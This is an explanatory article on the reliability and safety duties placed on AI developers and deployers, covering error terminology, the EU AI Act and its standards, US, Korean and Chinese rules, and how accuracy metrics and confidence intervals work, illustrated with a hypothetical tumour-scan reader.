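# Reliability and safety duties for AI developers: how the public is protected from AI errors

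## What is an AI error, and who has a duty to prevent it?

Reliability and safety duties for artificial intelligence (AI) are the obligations that laws, technical standards and government policies place on those who build and use AI systems, to keep the systems' mistakes rare and the damage small. An AI system is software that turns an input (a medical scan, a photograph, a question) into an output (a diagnosis, a name, an answer). Most current systems do this using patterns learned in training from large numbers of examples. Hospitals use them to read scans, police forces to compare faces and car companies to steer vehicles.

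All AI systems make mistakes, and nobody knows how to build one that makes none. The duties therefore usually cover how often a system may be wrong, how much damage a mistake may do, who has to look for mistakes and who pays for them, rather than banning error outright. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who worked on the same problems in computers, aircraft and medical equipment long before AI came into wide use.

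### From a wrong output to a harm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help read chest scans. The system gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of a tumour and flags every scan that scores above 0.5, its decision threshold. One patient has a small tumour, but the scan scores 0.31, so the system does not flag it. This is an error, meaning a wrong output, but it has not yet affected the patient. A radiologist may look at the same scan, spot the tumour and order a biopsy, which would prevent the error from affecting the patient's care.

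A busy radiologist may instead trust the missing flag and sign the scan off as clear. This is a failure in use, because the hospital has given the patient a wrong result. The patient goes home with a tumour that nobody is treating or monitoring. That is a hazard, meaning a situation that can lead to injury. The hazard may not lead to injury if, for example, a scan for a broken rib the next month shows the tumour. Harm is the injury itself, which in this case occurs when the cancer spreads and a treatment that would have worked earlier no longer does.

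Computer scientists have long distinguished errors from failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. They defined an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. In a hospital AI that detects tumours, the fault might be a shortage of small tumours among the training examples. They also pointed out that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

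Whether a missing flag is a failure or an internal error depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the software alone, the missing flag is already a failure, because the radiologist has received a wrong result. If the system is the whole reading service, including the radiologist, it is an internal error that a person can still catch. This matters when reading a developer's test results, because the developer can measure the software's error rate, but patients are affected by the failure rate of the whole service.

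People can catch AI errors, but they can also turn a sound output into a failure. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analysed a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. If the recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, a controller may start to ignore all of them, or follow them without understanding them. Either response can go badly even when the recommendation was good. The scenario draws on a real incident in December 2023, in which a controller under a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

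Hazards also differ in severity. Safety engineers measure risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, so a count of errors is a poor guide to risk unless someone also grades the consequences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare AI systems, and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

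### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, took its definitions of these four words from international technical standards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A claim that a system is reliable therefore means little unless it specifies the length of time and the conditions.

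Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, or to the values people accept as true. For medical scans, the accepted truth might be a biopsy result or the majority view of three radiologists. Testers call this accepted truth the reference standard, and it can be wrong.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from those in the tests. Larwood and colleagues ask whether performance will "degrade gracefully" near or slightly beyond the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. They distinguish this from stability, which concerns small changes to the input. The hospital's system is unstable near its threshold, because a scan that scores 0.49 and a nearly identical one that scores 0.51 get opposite results. Accuracy and robustness can conflict. A developer who tunes a system closely to one hospital's scanner may get excellent results there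 and poor ones everywhere else.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the system does its task. No useful system is free of all risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. That definition suits a reactor controller better than a system that reads medical scans, which can injure people one at a time for years without any event that looks like a catastrophe.

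A reliable system can be unsafe. For example, a chemistry tutor that answers every question correctly would also do so for someone who wants to make a poison, and its reliability would be part of the danger. Yu and colleagues make a similar comparison between two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, but one may judge it less safe because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

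An AI system can be unreliable without being unsafe. If a phone app that identifies garden birds by their song gets a third of them wrong, no one is harmed. The same error rate in an app that tells foragers which mushrooms they can eat could kill people. Safety depends on how the software is used and by whom, as well as on the software, so a developer cannot establish it by testing the software alone.

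### False alarms and misses

A system that sorts cases into "yes" and "no" can err by reporting something that is not there (a false positive) or by missing something that is (a false negative). The invented counts below show what the hospital's system might do with 1,000 scans, 20 of which contain a tumour.

| | Tumour present | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 18 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
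| System clears the scan | 2 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system catches, is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it clears, is 931 ÷ 980 = 95%. Accuracy, which in advertisements usually means the share of all results that are right, is (18 + 931) ÷ 1,000 = 94.9%.

That last figure is less impressive when compared with the accuracy of a program that clears every scan without looking at it. Such a program would be right 980 times in 1,000, or 98%, and would miss every tumour. When a condition is rare, overall accuracy depends mostly on the healthy scans. The table also shows that a good system can produce mostly false alarms. Of the 67 scans it flags, only 18 contain a tumour, so a flag is right about 27% of the time (18 ÷ 67). Statisticians call this share the precision.

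The developer or the hospital can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the decision threshold. Suppose a lower threshold lets the system catch 19 of the 20 tumours but raises false positives from 49 to 147. Sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 85% (833 ÷ 980). One more patient gets an early diagnosis, and 98 more healthy people get a worrying phone call and perhaps a biopsy. The developer or the hospital cannot settle by calculation whether that is a good exchange. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment, and notes that some failures do more harm than others.

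Which type of error is worse depends on the field. On a cancer scan, most people would fear a missed cancer more than a false alarm. In policing, a false positive can be worse. Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, spoke of parents who went to jail after facial recognition tools misidentified them.

### Why learned systems differ from ordinary software

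A payroll program follows rules that a programmer wrote. If a payslip is wrong, someone can compare the program with the tax rules and correct the faulty line. Nobody can write down the rule for recognising a tumour, so the developer collects scans that radiologists have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The examples replace a complete specification, and where they are sparse or mislabelled, the developer has no document to check the result against.

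Ordinary software can also have an inadequate specification, which Avižienis and colleagues counted as one of the two reasons a service fails, the other being a departure from the specification. Learned systems normally have inadequate specifications. For programs that write text or make pictures, the idea of a correct output may not even apply, and Larwood and colleagues prefer to ask whether an output is "acceptable".

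The errors are also statistical. There may be no faulty line of code to repair behind the two missed tumours in the table. The developer can retrain the model on more small tumours, but the new version may catch those two and miss two others that the old one caught. A test gives an error rate across many cases, which holds only for cases like those in the test and may not capture rare errors at all.

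Finally, an AI system's behaviour can change. Performance drops when the incoming data differ from the training data, a well-known effect that Yu and colleagues want testers to treat as a safety problem. For example, a program that nobody has altered can get worse when the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to serve an older population. Behaviour can also change when the developer replaces the model in an update, while the hospital's routines stay the same. Chatbots add deliberate randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

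Small or old systems can also raise these problems. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) mentions a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to sort its patients by risk. The score uses logistic regression, a statistical method far older than modern AI, but US federal guidance still counts such models as AI.

### Developers, deployers and the three times of duty

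The developer builds an AI system and puts it on the market. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, calls the developer the "provider". The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital. The developer chooses the training data, runs the main tests and writes the instructions. The hospital decides which patients' scans go through the system, on which machines, and how much time a radiologist gets to question its results.

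For this reason, NIST spreads responsibility for safe operation across developers and deployers: responsible design, clear information for deployers, sensible decisions by deployers and end users, and records of risk that draw on actual incidents. This arrangement is weak where the two don't share information. A hospital may learn a year later that the AI missed a tumour on a scan, but the developer is the one who can change the model, so fulfilling the duty to prevent the next miss depends on information passing between them.

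One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a government agency builds its own software. A hospital that retrains a purchased system on its own scans has taken on some of the developer's work. Avižienis and colleagues similarly classed every modification during use as development in ordinary computing.

Duties apply at three times:

- Before release, the developer tests the system and reduces the risks that the tests reveal, and a careful hospital tries it on its own patients.
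- During use, both watch for errors by comparing results with later diagnoses, and they correct or withdraw the system if it gets worse.
- After harm, someone has to report what happened and repair the cause, and the law of product liability may require the developer to compensate the patient.

### Early statements of a right to systems that work

The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, set out duties of this kind in Brussels in October 2018, before most governments had any law on AI. Its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) place primary responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI systems. One of the twelve principles reads: "Institutions must ensure the accuracy, reliability, and validity of decisions." A separate duty to assess public safety covers only systems that control physical devices, which would leave out a scan reader. The accompanying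 memorandum adds that institutions should assess a system before and during deployment, and abandon the project if the assessment reveals substantial risks. The guidelines set no numerical standard for accuracy, and The Public Voice could only urge governments to adopt them.

Four years later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy backed the idea in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The first of the document's five principles is that people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems. Nelson put it more simply at the launch: "the systems you use should work". The principle calls for testing before deployment, continued monitoring, and independent evaluation, with results made public where possible. It also allows for keeping a system out of use because of test results.

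The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* describes the Blueprint as a non-binding white paper that creates no legal right and does not constitute government policy. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), senior officials expected enforcement to come sector by sector, through departments such as Health and Human Services.

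Parts of the Blueprint became binding, but only within the federal government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to set required practices for government AI, based partly on the Blueprint. The resulting memorandum of March 2024 repeated some of the Blueprint's sentences on testing, as Friedler and Selbst show by comparing the texts. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring the AI systems covered by the memorandum into compliance or stop using them.

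President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that April the budget office replaced the memorandum. Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change. Testing before deployment, monitoring and the rule to comply or stop all remained, but the new memorandum dropped the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let them opt out. Friedler helped to write the Blueprint and so has some reason to see its influence, but the new text supports the finding. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks. High-impact AI means systems with significant effects on matters such as health, safety or civil rights. The memorandum governs only the agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so a company that sells a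 scan reader to a private hospital owes the patient nothing under it.

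## What does the law require before an AI system is released?

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts an AI system on the EU market, including private companies and developers outside Europe. Its strictest duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, but none of those duties is in force yet. The first were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law of 8 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must now comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, must comply from 2 August 2028.

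### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess before sale. This test appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A scan reader that needs such an assessment under medical device law meets the test. The 2026 amendment excludes software that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless a malfunction would endanger people's health or safety.

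A system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. They include scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who can get a loan and identifying people remotely by their faces, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law.

A developer can take its system off this list by showing that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs into a standard layout. The developer decides this itself but must document the decision before release and register the system. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour, so software that predicts which applicants will do well in a job could not qualify.

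The Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to vehicle and aviation law, so the duties described below do not apply directly to a driverless car.

### Risk management and testing

Article 9 requires the developer to manage risks for as long as the system exists. The developer of a scan reader would begin by listing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it as intended, such as a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy, and estimating how likely and severe each one is. It would do the same for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital using software built for adults to read children's scans.

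The Act then requires the developer to reduce the risks in a set order. Where technically feasible, the developer removes or reduces a risk through design, perhaps by adding more scans of small tumours to the training data. Next, it controls the risks it cannot remove, for instance by sending every scan that scores near the threshold to a second radiologist. Finally, it informs the hospital about the remaining risks and offers training where appropriate. Once hospitals are using the system, the developer feeds data on its performance back into the same process.

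The Act requires that the residual risk, which is the risk left after these steps, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It provides no scale for judging this. The developer judges first because it runs the process, and an authority can disagree later.

Before release, the developer must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting the thresholds beforehand matters because a company that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. If the developer sets a minimum sensitivity of 90% and the test shows 88%, it has a failure to fix or explain. But nothing in Article 9 would have stopped it from setting the minimum at 85%.

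Article 10 adds that the training and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. A developer that trained and tested its scan reader only in large city hospitals would have trouble meeting this requirement if it sold the system to rural clinics with older scanners.

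### What counts as "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It does not define "appropriate", but Article 8 ties all the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing products find 95% of tumours in scans of comparable patients, a developer whose product finds 80% would struggle to call that appropriate, even if it had set its own threshold at 80%.

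The wording on robustness is stricter. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other software interact with them. The Act suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans. A system that keeps learning after release needs protection against feedback loops, in which it learns from its own biased outputs. Developers must also guard against deliberate attacks, such as inputs altered to make the model fail.

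Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The legislators evidently did not think adequate ones existed for every use.

The law is more exact about disclosing accuracy than about achieving it. Under Annex IV, the developer's technical file must include the metrics used, an explanation of why they suit the system, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The file must also give the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is intended to be used on. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. A hospital can therefore compare two AI systems that read medical scans before buying one, provided their developers measured the same thing.

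These duties do less for a patient or a job applicant, because the technical file is for authorities and outside assessors, and the instructions are for the organisation that uses the system. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical file.

### Who checks the developer's work

For most stand-alone systems, the developer checks its own work, and no outsider has to see the test results before the system goes on sale. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, reviews its own procedures and technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

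Medical devices and other regulated products go through the assessment required by their own product law. This often involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The notified body also checks whether the product meets the AI Act's requirements. The 2026 amendment clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

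Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces, are a special case among stand-alone systems. Developers may assess their own biometric systems only if they have fully applied the official technical standards. If there are no such standards, someone outside the company must do the assessment. Delays in writing the standards therefore lead to more scrutiny of face recognition. They don't have this effect on CV-sorting software, because its developers assess it themselves whether or not a standard exists.

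*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, warns that relying on self-assessment could weaken oversight and the protection of fundamental rights. The warning applies especially to accuracy, because the same company chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration.

The law includes some safeguards. By signing, the developer takes legal responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to other stand-alone systems without a new law, but it must consider whether enough notified bodies are available.

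### How technical standards fill in the law

Article 15 does not specify what developers should measure or how. The EU usually fills such gaps with a harmonised standard, a technical document that turns a legal requirement into detailed instructions. The European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that, since 1985, EU product laws have contained only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to such standards.

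The Commission asks private standards organisations to write a standard. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI dates from June 2021. The Commission then assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows the standard is then presumed to have met the requirements it covers. A developer may comply in another way, but must show that it meets those requirements.

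One of these standards, EN 18286, completed the process when the Commission published its reference in October 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the company's written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring. A developer can follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell an inaccurate product, because the standard doesn't cover how well the system performs. The standard on risk management, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft, which went to the national standards bodies for comment in May.

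Work on a European standard for AI accuracy has gone back to an earlier stage. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2025), listed a draft called prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness, with comments due by 6 January 2026. That number now belongs to a document on transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a database of technology standards. The German standards body, DIN, still lists prEN 18229-2 under its old title, but the summary below the title describes transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate project on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, which began on 4 August 2026. DIN also lists a project on robustness that began the same day.

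The registers list no reason for the change. The committee most likely split its two original drafts into five and gave accuracy its own part. If so, prEN 18229-4 replaces the accuracy half of the old prEN 18229-2, and the new Part 2 contains no accuracy requirements.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | Draft out for comment from 28 May 2026 |
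| 2 | Transparency | 13 | German edition of the draft due in January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | Project began 4 August 2026 |

The accuracy standard may well arrive late. CEN plans to publish the logging part on 30 May 2027, a year after its draft went out for comment. At that pace, an accuracy draft would have to go out by early December 2026 to become a standard before the duties for stand-alone systems begin, and the Commission would still need time to assess it. The process could be faster, because the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to let delayed AI standards skip the formal vote that normally follows the comment stage, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

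If the standards are late, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead, which create the same presumption. A developer that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards carry legal weight, so it matters who drafts them. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, drew on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. It found that large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, were deeply involved, while independent experts and civil society groups had fewer people and too little money.

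The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of the drafters' employers and clients, along with the committee's minutes and working papers. In August 2025, about six weeks after the complaint, the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

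In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described closer supervision than that answer suggests. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can also refuse to publish a reference to a standard that does not meet the legal requirements. But it maintained that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that does meet them. Many technical choices could satisfy a requirement as open as "appropriate" accuracy, so the drafters have considerable freedom.

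The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society, but urged it to use its influence to make the standards bodies more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public on 27 November.

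The EU's highest court has ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards. The court did not decide whether this interest extends to minutes and lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman pointed out in April. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, but the Commission has a chance to act on them. It has proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation, as Adach reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

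### Methods without numbers

Even if the process were open and on time, it would probably not produce a minimum accuracy. The logging draft, for example, gives developers a way to work out how long to keep logs but doesn't set the period. The Act requires developers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Under CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, a developer whose system could cause irreversible harm must keep them for as long as it takes to identify the harm and trace its cause, which could be years for a missed tumour.

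The accuracy standard will probably do the same, because its scope is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu. It can specify how developers should choose a metric, assemble a test set and report the results. It cannot sensibly set a minimum sensitivity, because the same figure would have to suit systems that read scans, sort CVs and mark exams, which make different kinds of mistakes and cause different amounts of harm. On this argument, each sector has to set its own figures, using the methods in the general standard.

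Critics reply that a duty with no numerical threshold is too vague to protect anyone. Corporate Europe Observatory fears that "permissive, light-weight standards" would leave the Act largely ineffective. A developer could follow every step of a good method and still pass by setting itself an easy threshold.

The argument for setting numbers sector by sector is sound where a sector has someone to set them. Medicine and transport have regulators with long experience of deciding how safe a product must be. Recruitment and exam scoring have no comparable product regulator, and their developers assess their own systems, so the law's vagueness is a weakness in those fields. The requirement to declare accuracy and the reference to the state of the art reduce this weakness only if an authority or a customer compares the declared figures with what other systems achieve.

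### The United States

The United States has no general law that requires developers to test AI before release, so the rules depend on the product. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, while carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. A company that sells CV-sorting software to private employers needs no federal approval, although discrimination law applies once employers use it.

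Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

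SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks and does not require a model to be accurate. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice falls outside that definition. SB 53 and the AI Act both leave the thresholds to the developer, but only SB 53 makes developers publish their reasoning, so that outsiders can criticise it.

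Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. According to a comparison by the news outlet Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

They differ most in what they would require before release:

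- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

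All three target the most powerful models. They would change little for tools that read scans or sort CVs, so even if Congress passed one of them, sector regulators and the states would still handle ordinary AI errors.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and resembles the EU law. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies must check in advance whether their system is high-impact. If it is, they must plan how to manage risks and protect users, arrange human supervision, and keep records of what they did. They must also be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy.

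China regulates public chatbots and image generators through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of their systems' output. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

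China sets numerical limits for some of its requirements. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), issued by the national committee for cybersecurity standards, requires providers to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A standard that covers many uses can therefore contain numerical limits, at least when the state has already decided which answers are unacceptable. The tests measure compliance with China's content rules, including its political ones, and a chatbot could pass them all while getting facts wrong.

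## How is an error rate measured?

A developer that advertises its system as 95% accurate has already made several decisions, and different ones would have given the same software a different figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes four: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. The first three determine the error rate. Each looks technical but also involves a judgment about which mistakes matter most.

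### Choosing a metric

Their main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. They cite a news report about an app claimed to be 99.8% accurate. If 2 in every 1,000 users had melanoma, an app that cleared everybody, like the program that cleared every chest scan, would match that figure while missing every melanoma.

The headline was a little more specific, giving 99.8% as the app's accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which probably means the share of its all-clears that are correct. The useless app would also score 99.8%, since 998 of its 1,000 all-clears are correct. The real app may be very good, but readers can't tell that from this figure alone.

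Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is harder to inflate. The useless app has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Balanced accuracy still gives the two rates equal weight, although a missed melanoma usually does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. A developer can correct for this by counting each miss as more than one false alarm. The hospital's scan reader, for example, missed 2 tumours and raised 49 false alarms at its original threshold, and missed 1 and raised 147 at the lower one. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the original threshold does less harm (equivalent to 149 false alarms, against 197), but if a miss is as bad as 200, the lower threshold does less harm (347 against 449). The two thresholds do equal harm when a miss is as bad as 98 false alarms.

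Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such number is ethically controversial, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. But a hospital makes this judgment even if it doesn't name a number. If it keeps the original threshold, it implicitly treats a miss as no worse than 98 false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

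About 73% of the scan reader's flags were false alarms, and this share rises as a condition gets rarer. The table shows a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity used on 100,000 people, 1 in 1,000 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

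The test catches 95 of the 100 people who have the condition. It also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 99,900 who don't, which is 4,995 people. About 98% of its 5,090 alarms are therefore false.

The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are right, is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of people tested who have the condition. In a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 5 has it, 83% of the same test's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in the general population, the test would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

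A test like this can still be useful. Only 5 of its 94,910 all-clears are wrong, so a clinic could use it to decide who needs a second, more accurate test. It is dangerous to treat an alarm as a diagnosis, or to quote the precision from a test set with an unrealistic mix of cases. Developers often fill half of a test set with positive cases because collecting rare cases at their natural rate is slow. This test would have a precision of 95% on such a set.

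### Combining several metrics

Developers often combine metrics into a single score because it makes products easy to rank. A common one is the F-score, a kind of average of sensitivity and precision. At its original threshold, the scan reader has a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 27%, which gives an F-score of 41%. At the lower threshold, it finds one more tumour, which raises its sensitivity to 95%, but its precision falls to 11% and its F-score drops by about half, to 20%.

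A developer can make the F-score favour sensitivity by raising a parameter called β, but the effect is hard to predict. With β set to 2, the original threshold still scores higher than the lower one, by 61% to 39%. The lower threshold scores higher only when β exceeds about 9. A reader who sees only the final score would struggle to work out how much weight the developer gave to missed tumours, which is why Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting each metric separately.

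Another popular measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It summarizes how well the system separates the two groups across all thresholds, so it does not show how many patients the system will miss at the threshold a hospital uses.

The AI Act's duty to report accuracy does not explicitly require separate figures for misses and false alarms.

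### Building the reference standard

All of these metrics compare the system's output with the reference standard, so any errors in the reference standard distort the result. For melanoma, the best evidence is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope. But doctors only biopsy moles that look suspicious. If the developer counts every other mole as harmless, a melanoma that both the doctor and the app missed will count as a correct all-clear. Following patients for several years would reveal some of these misses, but some patients drop out.

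Developers can instead ask experts to label the images. For example, a panel of dermatologists might label 1,000 moles, 100 of which are melanomas. The panel recognises 90 of the melanomas and wrongly labels 18 harmless moles as melanoma. A perfect system would flag exactly the 100 real melanomas, but measured against the panel's labels, it would appear to catch only 90 of 108, a sensitivity of 83%. A worse system that copied all the panel's mistakes would score 100%. If developers treat the experts' labels as correct, they therefore cannot show that their system is better than those experts.

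Experts also disagree with one another. The developer can take a majority vote, have the panel discuss the case until it agrees, or ask a more senior expert to decide. A vote usually hides the disagreement, because a 2–1 decision produces the same label as a unanimous one. Leaving out the disputed cases makes the test easier. If later biopsies show that a system was correct on 95% of the 900 cases the experts agreed on and 60% of the 100 they disputed, its overall accuracy was 91.5%, but a developer that left out the disputed cases would report 95%.

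Testers can check how often the experts agree before relying on their labels, but they need to allow for chance. Two radiologists who each flag 10% of scans at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the scan unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. If two radiologists each flag 10% of scans but agree on 90% of them, they score 0.44, because they have covered 8 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement.

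### How far off a result could be by chance

The scan reader caught 18 of the 20 tumours in its test. Another 20 tumours might have included more or fewer difficult ones, so it could have caught 16 or all 20. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

For a large sample, the 95% interval is the measured rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of cases. If a system catches 1,800 of 2,000 tumours, the interval is 90% plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. If it catches 18 of 20, the same formula gives an upper limit of 103%, which is impossible. Statisticians use other methods for small samples, such as the Wilson interval in the table below.

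| Tumours in the test | Tumours caught | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 89% to 91% |

If testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. The interval for sensitivity depends on the number of tumours, not the number of scans. A test on 1,000 scans with only 20 tumours leaves open whether the system misses 3% of tumours or 30%. A rival product that caught 19 of the same 20, one more than this system, would have a measured sensitivity of 95%.

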